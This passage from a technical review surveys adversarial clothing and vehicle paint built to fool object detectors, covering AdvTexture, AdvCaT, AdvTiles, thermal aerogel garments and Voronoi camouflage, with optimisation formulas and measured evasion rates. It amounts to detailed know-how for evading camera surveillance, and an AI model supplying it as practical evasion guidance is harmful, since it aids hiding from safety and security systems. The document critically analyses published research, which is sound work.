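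The generator should produce crops with these probabilities. A standard measure of the mismatch between its actual distribution $q$ and the target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here works out as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{adv}})=\mathbb E_{q}\big[U(\tilde\tau)\big]-H(q)+\log Z$$

Lowering the average energy makes the crops more effective. The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied they are, and $\log Z$ is fixed. Without the entropy term, the generator could produce the same good crop for every latent input. This would severely restrict a convolutional generator, because every cell of the grid would produce the same small block of pixels.

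Entropy is hard to calculate directly, so Hu and colleagues replace it with the mutual information between a crop and its latent, which measures how much can be learned from the crop about the numbers it came from. Since the latent completely determines the crop, they treat the difference between entropy and mutual information as a constant. They note that this constant is infinite for continuous values, so the derivation is more a motivation than a strict proof.

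A second network, $T$, helps to estimate the mutual information. It receives a crop and a latent, and learns to give a high score if they belong together and a low one if they don't. Both networks are trained to raise

$$\hat I=\mathbb E\big[-\mathrm{sp}(-T(\tilde\tau,z))\big]-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sp}(T(\tilde\tau,z'))\big],\qquad \mathrm{sp}(t)=\log(1+e^{t})$$

where $z$ is the latent that produced the crop and $z'$ is an unrelated one. If crops reveal nothing about their latents, $T$ can do no better than score every pair 0, and $\hat I$ is −1.39. If $T$ scores true pairs 2 and false pairs −2, $\hat I$ rises to −0.25, close to its upper limit of 0. The generator can therefore raise $\hat I$ by making different latents produce recognisably different crops. Hu and colleagues did not test a version without this term, so it is unclear how much it contributes.

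### Stage two: a tile whose edges wrap around

After the first stage, any random latent produces a fairly effective texture. The second stage freezes the generator and searches the latents for a particularly good one. Optimising a latent for a whole roll of cloth would be difficult, so the attack optimises a tile of only 4 by 4 cells, or 2,048 numbers, and repeats it.

The generator needs an input of 9 by 9 cells, which is larger than the tile. Toroidal cropping fills this input by wrapping around the tile's edges. Anyone who moves off the right edge comes back in on the left, and anyone who moves off the bottom comes back in at the top. Joining the edges of a sheet in this way gives a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. If the sample starts at row $a$ and column $b$ of the tile, its cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is

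$$z_{\text{sample}}(i,j)=z_{\text{local}}\big((a+i)\bmod 4,\;(b+j)\bmod 4\big)$$

with all rows and columns counted from zero. For example, label the tile's cells A to P, and start at row 2 and column 3, which is cell L:

$$\begin{array}{cccc}A&B&C&D\\E&F&G&H\\I&J&K&L\\M&N&O&P\end{array}\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\begin{array}{ccccccccc}L&I&J&K&L&I&J&K&L\\P&M&N&O&P&M&N&O&P\\D&A&B&C&D&A&B&C&D\\H&E&F&G&H&E&F&G&H\\L&I&J&K&L&I&J&K&L\\P&M&N&O&P&M&N&O&P\\D&A&B&C&D&A&B&C&D\\H&E&F&G&H&E&F&G&H\\L&I&J&K&L&I&J&K&L\end{array}$$

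The first row of the sample uses columns 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the tile's row 2. The rows follow the same cycle, so the fifth and ninth rows repeat the first. Each side of the sample covers the four-cell cycle twice, plus one cell, so L appears nine times among the sample's 81 cells. The six other cells in L's row or column of the tile appear six times each, and the remaining nine appear four times each.

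Each optimisation step picks a random starting point, runs the sample through the generator, pastes the result onto people and calculates the gradient. The gradient for each cell of the tile is the sum over all its copies. There are 16 possible starting points, so over many steps every cell is optimised in the same way, and the joins between tiles are no different from the rest of the pattern. The attacker can then repeat the tile to cover a piece of cloth of any size.

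### How much each stage contributes

Hu and colleagues ran the same digital test on simpler versions of the attack. The figures are YOLOv2's AP on random crops.

| Version | AP |
|---|---|
| Both stages (AdvTexture) | 0.362 |
| Generator with random latents | 0.470 |
| Toroidal cropping on a 300-pixel tile, no generator | 0.664 |
| Ordinary cropping from a 300-pixel pattern, no generator | 0.606 |
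| Ordinary cropping from a 900-pixel pattern, no generator | 0.855 |

A random crop of AdvTexture is almost as effective as the whole patch from Thys and colleagues, which gave 0.352. Most of the gain seems to come from the generator, since it reaches 0.470 without the second stage.

Wrapping allows the tile to be repeated over a whole garment, but it does not itself make the pattern stronger. At 300 pixels, the wrapped pattern did slightly worse than one trained with ordinary cropping, probably because a 150-pixel crop can start at 90,000 places on the wrapped tile but only 22,801 on the unwrapped one, and the pattern has to work at all of them. The poor result for the 900-pixel pattern shows why repeating a smaller tile is useful. Each crop covers only a thirty-sixth of the 900-pixel pattern, so any one part of it gets few updates.

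The comparison between 0.664 and 0.362 probably exaggerates the value of the generator. A crop of the full method's texture is nine cells wide and the tile is four, so every crop contains at least two complete repeats in each direction. Without the generator, the crop is half as wide as the tile and never contains a complete repeat. Some of the difference may come from the shorter repeat, an advantage Enlarge-and-Repeat had already used on simulated cars.

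### Shirts, skirts and dresses

For the physical tests, Hu and colleagues printed the textures on polyester and hired a tailor to make T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway. The researchers took 32 frames from each of the six videos, for a total of 192 frames per garment. The scores are mean ASRs over nine confidence thresholds, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

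Against YOLOv2, the dress scored 0.893, the T-shirt 0.771 and the skirt 0.287, compared with 0.092 for random colours. Garments with more patterned cloth in view scored higher. The T-shirt's 0.771 appears to come from the indoor videos alone, because a separate breakdown gives 0.771 indoors and 0.714 outdoors, and the score for all 192 frames is 0.743. The dress and skirt figures may also cover only the indoor videos.

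The T-shirt worked almost every time from directly in front or behind, but less often from the side, where less of the cloth is visible. AdvTexture therefore solves the problem of misaligned fragments, but not that of a small visible area. Tiled versions of the two older patches worked from more directions than single patches did, but scored below 0.5 from almost every angle.

The texture was less effective at longer distances. The T-shirt's score fell from 0.791 at 1.6 metres to 0.257 at 7 metres, which would be a serious limitation against many surveillance cameras.

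Textures optimised for other detectors also worked on T-shirts, scoring 0.930 against Faster R-CNN, 0.855 against Mask R-CNN and 0.701 against YOLOv3. Random colours scored 0.000 against all three. Hu and colleagues got the YOLOv3 score after halving the size of the video frames, which someone trying to avoid a real camera couldn't do. YOLOv3 has separate branches for objects of different sizes, and the people in the full-size frames were too large for the middle branch. The texture was probably strongest against that branch, because it had produced 62.8% of the boxes in the training photographs.

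### Boxes that the 0.5 threshold ignores

In 2023, four of the six people who created AdvTexture helped develop its successor, AdvCaT, and retested the older texture digitally against Faster R-CNN. Its attack success rate was 99.98% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but 21.73% at 0.1.

Subtracting the ASRs at neighbouring thresholds shows how well the best remaining box fits. The table gives the results, in per cent of images, for the four thresholds that Hu and colleagues tested.

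| Highest IoU of any confident "person" box | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.01, or no box | 1.44 | 95.18 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 20.29 | 4.03 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 65.32 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 12.93 | 0.12 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

With AdvTexture, the best box had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.3 in about two thirds of images. In example pictures, such boxes lie inside the person's outline and cover 10% to 30% of the true box.

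Hu and colleagues did not test why these boxes remain with AdvTexture. They may remain because the attack optimised flat crops pasted onto parts of people in photographs, rather than a whole figure dressed in the pattern. AdvCaT's optimisation used a 3D figure in a patterned shirt and trousers.

The weakness may not apply to every detector. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* includes a simulated test against YOLOv3, with cameras angled down at 40 to 70 degrees. AdvTexture's success rate was 82.3% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, 80.7% at 0.1 and 76.9% at 0.01, so most of its successes in this test were real disappearances. AdvCaT reached only 38.8% to 41.5%. AdvTexture's results varied widely between videos, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, and it did better from steeper angles (91.7% at 70 degrees, compared with 67.1% at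 40). The rescoring casts doubt on the Faster R-CNN result in particular, but physical results scored only at 0.5 remain hard to interpret.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* still uses the old IoU threshold of 0.5, counting a physical attack as successful if no "person" box exceeds it. It cites the 2023 work as a precedent, although that work used 0.1 for most of its results.

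### Is a special texture necessary?

A more recent retest suggests that covering the whole outfit matters a great deal, even with an ordinary patch. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which describes camouflage assembled from learnable tiles, tested older patterns against YOLOv5 in simulation, each first as a single patch and then tiled over all the clothing. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

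| Pattern | Single patch | Tiled over the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 12.6 | 62.1 |
| T-SEA, a patch from 2023 | 41.2 | 94.6 |
| AdvReal, a patch from 2026 | 72.5 | 97.2 |
| AdvTexture | 39.1 | 96.9 |

An unoptimised camouflage print scored 12.8%. Tiling helped every pattern, evidently because the extra patterned area outweighs the effect of misalignment. This seems to contradict the 2022 finding that tiling ruins a patch, but that digital test compared a whole patch with misaligned crops, without the large increase in patterned area that comes from tiling a garment. AdvTexture's design still gives it a large advantage over the 2019 patch. Two newer patches did about as well as AdvTexture once tiled, even though they weren't designed for random cropping.

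AdvTexture is also "very conspicuous to humans", as Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023. Its objective rewards smoothness but includes nothing to make the pattern resemble normal clothing. They also thought a natural-looking version would be difficult to make because the pattern has to repeat. For example, a T-shirt covered in pictures of dogs would look odd, even though one with a single dog would not.

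### A repeating pattern of heat

In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to thermal cameras, which record surface temperature instead of colour. Ink barely shows up on a thermal camera, so they made the pattern from pieces of aerogel, a very good insulator. The aerogel blocks body heat, so the areas it covers look dark and the rest of the garment looks bright.

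The basic tile is a 20 by 20 grid of squares, each either insulated or not, and resembles a QR code. The attack repeats the tile five times in each direction, takes random crops between half and one and a half tiles wide, warps them with TPS and pastes them onto people in thermal photographs. The optimisation adjusts the tile directly, without a generator.

A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the Gumbel-softmax method, which replaces each choice with a number that is nearly always close to 0 or 1 but can still change smoothly. If $\pi_1$ is the probability that a square is bright and $\pi_0=1-\pi_1$ the probability that it is dark, the square's brightness during optimisation is

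$$\tilde p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[(g_1+\log\pi_1)-(g_0+\log\pi_0)]/\tau\big)}$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are random noise and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. With $\pi_1=0.7$, $g_1=0.2$ and $g_0=0.5$, the difference in square brackets is 0.55 and the brightness is 0.996. The attack adjusts the probabilities, and the finished pattern rounds each square to fully dark or fully bright. A small penalty on dark squares saves aerogel and lets the garment breathe. It cost little: raising its weight from 0 to 1 cut the insulated share from 52.0% to 44.3%, while the fall in the detector's AP shrank only from 89.2 to 87.2 points.

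Zhu and colleagues optimised the pattern against a version of YOLOv3 trained on thermal images. For the physical test, they filmed five volunteers turning on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres, indoors and outdoors, and used 900 frames for each type of clothing. The table shows by how many points each pattern lowered the detector's AP.

| Pattern | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 87.7 | 64.6 |
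| Random squares | 57.9 | 28.3 |
| Fully insulated | 30.1 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary clothing | – | 4.0 |

Covering the whole garment with insulation was much less effective than insulating about half of it in the right pattern. Random squares achieved two thirds of the optimised pattern's effect in the digital test and 44% of it in the physical test, so a good part of the result comes from having any strong pattern of hot and cold. As with AdvTexture, the garment was least effective when seen from the side. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, its success rate stayed above 80% between 3 and 7 metres and fell faster beyond that.

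Zhu and colleagues put the cost of the garment at under 50 US dollars and suggested that it could be mass-produced. But *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, a follow-up also led by Zhu, reports that making the garment took seven people more than 15 days and that the insulation stuck to the outside looked strange. The new design drops the repeating pattern and uses a 3D model to choose positions and angles for 36 aerogel squares inside an ordinary-looking coat. Against the newer YOLOv9, the coat hid its wearer in 80.11% of frames indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% for randomly placed squares. Above about 30 °C, the aerogel is nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades. Neither kind of thermal clothing works against a visible-light camera. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T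 Pattern* (2026) addresses this with clothes designed to evade detectors that combine visible and thermal images.

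## Clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage, 2023–2026

Because AdvTexture was conspicuous, Hu and colleagues based its 2023 successor, AdvCaT (adversarial camouflage texture), on digital camouflage, a common clothing print made of small rectangles in a few colours. Camouflage blotches have no fixed shape, so an attacker can rearrange them without making the print look wrong, which would be much harder with stripes. The attacker chooses the colours in advance, and the optimisation mainly decides where each colour goes.

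### Colour regions from control points

Hu and colleagues noticed that the clusters of colour in digital camouflage are roughly polygons, like the regions of a Voronoi diagram. The diagram divides a sheet into regions by assigning every spot to the nearest of several control points scattered over it. If each control point has a colour, moving the points changes the shapes of the coloured regions.

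An ordinary Voronoi diagram has no useful gradient. Moving a control point slightly changes nothing at most pixels, and abruptly flips the colour of a few pixels at the boundaries. AdvCaT therefore uses a soft version, in which each pixel $x$ has a probability of getting each colour $k$:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{w_k(x)}{\sum_{i} w_i(x)},\qquad w_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N_P}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

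Here $b_{ij}$ is the position of the $j$-th of the $N_P$ control points for colour $i$, and $\alpha$ is the smoothing radius.

Suppose a pixel is at distance 1 from a green control point and 2 from a brown one, with no others nearby. With a smoothing radius of 1, the weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the pixel is green with probability 0.73. With a radius of 0.2, that probability rises to 0.99. As the radius shrinks towards zero, the soft diagram approaches the ordinary one.

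AdvCaT then averages the probabilities over small squares of neighbouring pixels. A penalty pushes control points of the same colour apart, because the regions could otherwise become too small to look like camouflage.

### Picking one colour for each pixel

Camouflage has a few distinct colours, so a pixel can't be a blend of 73% green and 27% brown. AdvCaT uses the Gumbel-softmax method to choose, as Zhu and colleagues did for the insulated squares in their thermal clothing. With more than two colours, the formula is

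$$c(x)=\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\exp\big((g_i+\log p_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k+\log p_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $c_i$ is a colour, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which has a useful property: the colour with the highest total $g_i+\log p_i$ is colour $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. The optimisation uses $\tau=0.3$, which gives nearly pure colours but keeps a usable gradient. For the printed clothes, each pixel simply gets the colour with the highest total.

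For the pixel that is green with probability 0.73, the logarithms of the probabilities are −0.31 for green and −1.31 for brown. Adding noise of 0.2 for green and 0.5 for brown gives totals of −0.11 and −0.81. The pixel is then 91% green during optimisation and entirely green in print. If the noise for brown were 1.8 instead, brown would have the higher total and the pixel would be printed brown.

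Hu and colleagues also let the optimisation adjust part of this noise:

$$g_i=-\log\!\Big(-\log\big((1-\lambda)\,u_i^{\text{fix}}+\lambda\,u_i^{\text{train}}\big)\Big)$$

Both $u$ values lie between 0 and 1. The first is random and fixed, and the optimisation can change the second. The constant $\lambda$ sets how far the optimisation can move the noise. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the fixed values for green and brown are both 0.5, it can move each colour's noise anywhere between −0.64 and 1.82, which is enough to overturn odds of about 12 to 1. With a smoothing radius of 1, the odds on green in the example are 2.7 to 1, so the optimisation can turn the pixel brown. With a radius of 0.2, they are 148 to 1, and the pixel stays green. The optimisation can therefore control individual pixels near the boundaries between regions, but not deep inside them.

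When Hu and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the attack became stronger but the print looked less like camouflage. The print looked strange at $\lambda=1$, and they chose 0.7 as a compromise.

### Why warping a sewing pattern goes wrong

AdvCaT's UV map is a sewing pattern made with the clothing-design program CLO3D, so distances on the map match distances on the cloth. Hu and colleagues call this map a geometrically plausible projection.

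On a real person, a T-shirt stretches and slides, so each part of the print ends up slightly away from its position on the 3D model. Warping the texture map to simulate this can cause errors at the side seams, because the front and back of the shirt meet there but are separate pieces on the map, with blank space between them. If the warp shifts the texture sideways, some pixels near a seam will take their colour from the blank space or from a neighbouring piece. In one example, slanting the texture slightly put black background on the front of the shirt and colours from the back on the sleeves.

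To fix this, Hu and colleagues made a second map, the topologically plausible projection, where neighbouring points on the garment are also neighbours. They "zipped" the pieces together with a program that gradually pulls the matching points of each seam towards each other, while spring-like forces resist changes in each triangle's shape. A limit on the step size keeps the triangles from flipping.

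The zipped map has the right neighbours but the wrong distances, so nobody could sew a shirt from it. The renderer therefore uses both maps. For each pixel of the image, it goes through five steps:

1. It finds the point on the sewing pattern that the pixel shows, and the position of that point within its triangle.
2. It finds the same position in the same triangle on the zipped map.
3. It moves the point slightly on the zipped map, using a thin-plate spline.
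4. It works out which triangle the point is in now, and where in that triangle.
5. It finds this new position on the sewing pattern and uses the colour there.

The warp may move a point on the front of the shirt, just beside the side seam, slightly towards the back. On the zipped map, the point then crosses the seam and lands on the back piece. The renderer uses the colour from the edge of the back piece, which is what a camera would record if the cloth had slipped round the body.

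AdvCaT also applies a 3D version of the thin-plate spline to the vertices of the mesh, which changes the shape of the body and clothes. In simulation, the pattern made without either kind of deformation became much less effective as the test deformations grew. Using only the 3D spline helped, but the pattern still became much less effective under the strongest deformations. Using only the zipped map kept the success rate high throughout, and adding the 3D spline improved it only slightly. These tests used the same kinds of deformation as the optimisation, which favours the patterns optimised with them, but the ranking was similar on a different 3D model of a person with no deformation.

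To bring the simulation closer to the printed clothes, Hu and colleagues also printed 729 colours on cloth, photographed them and fitted a formula for how each colour changes. They rendered the person most often from the angles at which the detector was still most confident.

### The printed clothes and the survey

The physical test filmed three people turning slowly 3 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, and produced 192 frames for each outfit. At the strict IoU threshold of 0.1, the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN was 85.94% for the full method, 19.27% for the pattern made without the mesh deformations and 0% for a random camouflage print. Each figure comes from a single outfit and six videos, but the gap between the first two is far too large to be chance. The result for the random print shows that not just any camouflage print would work.

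The results were almost the same indoors (86.46%) and outdoors (85.42%). Hu and colleagues also optimised patterns against YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. Those patterns scored 94.53% and 88.77% in simulation, compared with 99.36% for the Faster R-CNN pattern. The physical results cover only Faster R-CNN.

Hu and colleagues tested how natural AdvCaT looked by showing 93 people, aged 18 to 57, pictures of eight T-shirts in random order. The shirts differed only in their prints. AdvCaT averaged 4.89 on a naturalness scale from 1 to 7. Two common textures averaged 5.05 and 6.08, and the five other adversarial patterns all scored significantly lower than AdvCaT.

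The participants only rated pictures and weren't asked to spot anyone, so the survey doesn't show whether a person in these clothes would stand out in a street or an office. They also judged only T-shirts, while the physical test used a T-shirt with matching trousers. In most places, a full camouflage outfit is less common than a camouflage T-shirt alone.

### AdvTiles

In *AdvTiles* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues argue that control points make it hard to refine one small part of the texture independently, because a limited number of points determines all the regions. Their method builds the camouflage from small square tiles and learns both the pattern on each tile and the layout of the tiles on the clothes.

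The final version uses 76 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, all in the same set of camouflage colours. For each tile, the optimisation can shift the coloured regions, sharpen or soften their boundaries, make their outlines more or less wavy, and change how much area each colour covers. Each edge of a tile has a label, and two tiles fit side by side if the labels on their touching edges match.

For each position on the clothes, the optimisation learns a score for every tile and converts the scores into probabilities with Gumbel-softmax. Unlike AdvCaT, it then uses a "straight-through" estimate:

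$$\hat H=\mathrm{sg}(H-P)+P$$

Here $P$ holds the probabilities and $H$ has a 1 for the most probable tile and a 0 for all others. The function $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves its input unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats the result as a constant. Suppose three tiles have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two $P$ terms cancel, so the picture contains only the first tile. But the gradient is the same as for a mixture of all three, so the optimisation can still raise the second tile's probability if that tile would work better.

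The main loss, as in AdvCaT, is the "person" confidence of the box that best fits the wearer. Three penalties discourage mismatched edges, sudden changes of colour across a join, and overuse of a few tiles. The overuse penalty is 0 when all 76 tiles appear equally often, about 0.68 when the pattern uses only four tiles in equal amounts, and 1 when a single tile covers everything. Because the edge penalty only discourages mismatches, some may remain in the finished pattern.

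Wang and colleagues render the clothes with 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), a fast method that represents a scene or person as many soft coloured blobs reconstructed from images. They keep the body's shape fixed and change only the colours of the blobs that make up the clothes. They then vary the viewpoint, distance and lighting, and place the person in street photographs that an image-editing model has altered to show sun, rain, dusk or night. This covers more kinds of weather and light than AdvCaT's simulation did, but the published description doesn't mention simulating wrinkles or slipping cloth, which had helped AdvCaT most once its patterns were printed on real clothes.

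### How well the tiles work

In the main simulated test, against YOLOv5, AdvTiles had an ASR of 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for AdvCaT and 12.8% for random camouflage. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they optimised AdvCaT against YOLOv5. If they used a pattern made for another detector, part of the gap would reflect imperfect transfer between detectors.

AdvTiles also caused some false alarms. Only 24.8% of the remaining "person" boxes were correct, which works out at roughly eight wrong boxes for every 100 people. With random camouflage there were about two, so most of these boxes probably don't come from other pedestrians in the street photographs. Some may lie on parts of the wearer, in which case an operator could still find the person.

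A separate simulated test compared the patterns at different distances. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Pattern | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 16.8 | 24.0 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 32.2 |
| AdvCaT | 65.2 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 33.5 | 29.1 |
| AdvTiles | 95.9 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 60.8 |

The rising figures for random camouflage show that the detector misses more people at a distance whatever they wear. At 9 metres, AdvCaT did no better than an unoptimised print, and AdvTiles had lost much of its lead.

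The viewing angle mattered just as much for AdvCaT. With the person turned by 45 degrees, AdvCaT scored 19.6%, compared with 14.1% for random camouflage and 97.3% for AdvTiles. With the camera 30 degrees above the horizontal, AdvCaT scored 15.1%, random camouflage 16.4% and AdvTiles 88.9%. Nearly all of AdvCaT's scores in these tests are well below the 73.6% it scored in the main comparison, while all of random camouflage's are above the 12.8% it scored there. The test conditions must have differed, so only scores from the same test can be compared reliably.

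Wang and colleagues also optimised patterns against newer detectors, including YOLOv13 (2025) and YOLO26 (2026). The average ASR across the detectors they tested was 86.2%. A pattern made for YOLOv8 had an ASR of 75.8% on YOLOv5 and 63.2% on YOLO26, so a pattern optimised against an older detector can still work against a recent one.

Their ablations varied the size and number of tiles. Tiles of 64 by 64 pixels worked best, with an ASR of about 93.8%. In the test of tile number, the ASR peaked at about 91.5% with 76 tiles, and adding more only slowed the optimisation. The final pattern combines these two settings and scored 97.5%, so differences of a few points between settings probably mean little. Neither ablation tests learning the tiles separately from learning their layout, so it is unclear whether both are necessary.

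For the physical test, Wang and colleagues filmed people wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, indoors and outdoors. AdvTiles succeeded in more than 90% of cases at most viewing angles around the body. AdvCaT's success varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The result is promising for a method that doesn't simulate moving cloth, but it is hard to compare with Hu and colleagues' 85.94% because Wang and colleagues present their results as a chart and example pictures, without an overall rate.

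Wang and colleagues describe AdvTiles as natural-looking, and it resembles a camouflage print in their pictures, but they report no survey like the one for AdvCaT.

### Fixed colours and movable regions

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applies the same idea more strictly. The pattern has 256 control points, each with a fixed colour from a camouflage palette such as "Sahara" or "Urban". The optimisation can only move these points. It cannot change individual pixels, and it needs no penalties to keep the pattern smooth or the colours printable. The result resembles splinter camouflage, a military style made of angular patches.

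The researchers optimised the patterns against YOLOv10 and, as a control, compared each with random patterns in the same palette that differed only in where the regions lay. They measured average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The patterns lowered AP only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.39–0.42, when pasted as patches onto people in photographs. When they completely covered the clothes of computer-generated people, AP fell from 0.59–0.70 to 0.26–0.29.

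Covering more of the person doesn't explain this difference, because AP fell by only 0.06 to 0.08 when the researchers put the patterns optimised as pasted patches onto the clothes of the computer-generated people. The pasted patches also had far fewer training images, so the optimisation has to include clothed figures, or at least a larger and more varied set of pictures.

Recolouring a finished pattern with a different palette removed nearly all of its effect. Changing just one colour, by lightening a dark green almost to lime, raised AP by about 0.17. A printer that gets one colour badly wrong could therefore remove much of the attack's effect, which is a good reason to calibrate colours, as Hu and colleagues did.

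The researchers did not print any patterns or test clothing on real people. They say that they make no claim of physical stealth, and that such a claim would need controlled studies of printing, moving cloth and human observers. Yet they conclude that people cannot distinguish the patterns from ordinary Voronoi patterns. This is plausible because both use the same shapes and colours, but they didn't test it. Even if it is true, people could still notice the wearer.

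### Blending into one background

An older method aimed to make the person hard to see. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, first optimised the texture of a 3D model of a person to match pictures of a particular landscape. They then changed some or all of the texture to fool YOLOv3, with a penalty for straying from the first-stage colours.

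The attacker can limit the visible changes by restricting the second stage to some of the model's 1,840 triangles. Differential evolution, a gradient-free search method, chooses the triangles. It starts with 20 random selections, alters and combines them, and keeps a new selection if it fools the detector better than the old one. In one test, 800 triangles chosen this way gave an ASR of 67.2%, compared with 59.4% for 800 random triangles and 65.1% for 1,600 random ones.

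The second stage made the clothing better at evading the detector but a worse match for its background. In a simulated forest, the landscape-matching texture alone had an ASR of 31.2%, and the second stage raised this to 76.2%. The average squared colour difference from the background rose from 169 to 299, still well below the 729 for the original clothes. In a desert, the landscape-matching texture alone already had an ASR of 70.2%. The second stage raised this to 90.0%, but it also more than quadrupled the colour difference, from 118 to 525.

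All of these tests were digital, and no one asked people to look for the figure. A texture that matches a desert would stand out in a forest. Sun and colleagues tried a version with a separate texture for each background, but real clothes would have to change colour to use it.

### What restricting colours and shapes costs

In principle, requiring a pattern to look like ordinary camouflage can only weaken an attack, because the best camouflage print can't be better than the best of all possible patterns. *CNCA* (2024), on vehicle paint, reports that loosening a limit on the adversarial part of the texture made the attack stronger, but people ranked the result as less natural.

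*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* offers the closest comparison for clothing. It used AdvCaT's 3D pipeline but removed the camouflage step and let every pixel vary. The printed clothes had an ASR of 96.09% against Faster R-CNN, about ten points higher than AdvCaT's 85.94%. However, the paper used the more lenient IoU threshold of 0.5 and randomly shifted the texture during optimisation to allow for sewing errors and different body shapes. Both differences favour the unrestricted clothes, so the camouflage restriction itself may lower ASR by less than ten points.

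The AdvTiles results suggest that a pattern can look like ordinary camouflage and lose very little effectiveness. AdvTiles scored 97.5% against YOLOv5, about the same as the best unrestricted patterns in the same test when they were tiled over the whole outfit. All of these scores are close to the maximum, though, so a harder test might still reveal a difference.

A restricted pattern can beat an unrestricted one if the attacker simulates the conditions better. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* describes clothes that use AdvCaT's control points with only six colours per garment, taken from photographs of clothes on sale and adjusted so that a printer can reproduce them. In simulated videos of a walking person, these clothes had an ASR of 94.7%, compared with 80.7% for AdvTexture. The restricted clothes had the advantage of a matching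 hat, and the researchers had optimised them for the same walking movements and steep camera angles as in the test.

The effect of matching a set of environmental colours on attack success rate (ASR) is less clear. Yan and colleagues found that penalising non-military colours and unsuitable contrast raised the texture's colour similarity to its surroundings from 64.22% to 75.32%, but they don't report an ASR without the penalties. They measured naturalness by colour alone, without human observers.

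The choice of palette seems to matter little if the attacker optimises for it from the start. Hu and colleagues made AdvCaT patterns in several colour combinations, and all had ASRs above 97% against Faster R-CNN in simulation. The five palettes in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* were also within 0.03 AP of one another on the clothed figures. But recolouring a finished pattern ruins it, so changing from forest to desert colours requires running the optimisation again.

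## Making vehicle paint look natural, 2021–2026

Most cars are a single colour, so almost any pattern stands out a little, even a camouflage print that would pass as ordinary on clothing. Designers of vehicle attacks have therefore imitated things people sometimes see on cars, such as stickers and graffiti, or tried to match the car to its surroundings.

### A smiley face on the car

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, from a team at Beihang University in Beijing, describes the partial-coverage attack that FCA later beat. The attack (DAS for short) tries to divert the attention of both the detector and people. For a neural network, "attention" here means a heat map, calculated from gradients, of the parts of the picture that most raise the score for "car". Different networks produce similar maps for the same picture, so the team expected an attack on the map to transfer well. It minimises

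$$L_d=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of connected hot regions, $G_k$ is the total heat in region $k$, $N_k$ is its size in pixels and $N$ is the size of the whole map. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has one hot region of 40 pixels, each with a heat of 0.8. The loss is 32/60, or 0.53. If the attack breaks this up into two regions of 10 pixels with a heat of 0.4, the loss falls to 4/90, or 0.04.

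To divert human attention, the attack starts from a familiar picture, such as a smiley-face sticker, and penalises departures from it:

$$L_e=\big\lVert(\beta E+1)\odot(T_{\text{adv}}-T_0)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $T_0$ is the car with the sticker, $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial version, and $E$ is 1 on the outlines of the sticker's picture and 0 elsewhere. With $\beta=8$, the penalty for changing a pixel on an outline is 81 times the penalty for changing one elsewhere, which helps keep the face recognisable.

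The team optimised the texture on YOLOv4's attention maps and tested it on four other detectors in CARLA. The detectors' scores fell by 16 to 24 points. MeshAdv did about as well against the two one-stage detectors but clearly worse against the two-stage ones. On a toy car, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 68 to 44, but YOLOv5 still scored 92.

In an experiment on image classifiers, one classifier recognised 74% of plain cars, 60% of cars with an almost unaltered smiley-face sticker and 40% of cars with the full attack, so the sticker alone accounts for about two fifths of the drop. Another classifier recognised more cars with the sticker (50%) than without it (41%).

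The team also asked 106 people to rate how natural four adversarial patterns looked, from 1 to 10, but didn't include an ordinary car for comparison. It reports that 60.4% found DAS natural, compared with 43.4% for the runner-up, MeshAdv, but doesn't explain which scores counted as "natural".

### What influences people's ratings

Three members of the DAS team later worked on Li and colleagues' eye-tracking study, which gave a different ranking. MeshAdv was rated best of the five attacks, even though it doesn't use a familiar picture. So imitating a sticker isn't necessary for a good rating, and it isn't clearly the best way to get one.

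The study used 2,688 simulated images of cars with seven kinds of paint: one from each of the five attacks, an ordinary painted design and a plain finish. The images varied in background, lighting, distance and viewing angle. The 126 raters came from a university campus, and their average age was 22. Each rated 320 images, and every image received at least ten ratings.

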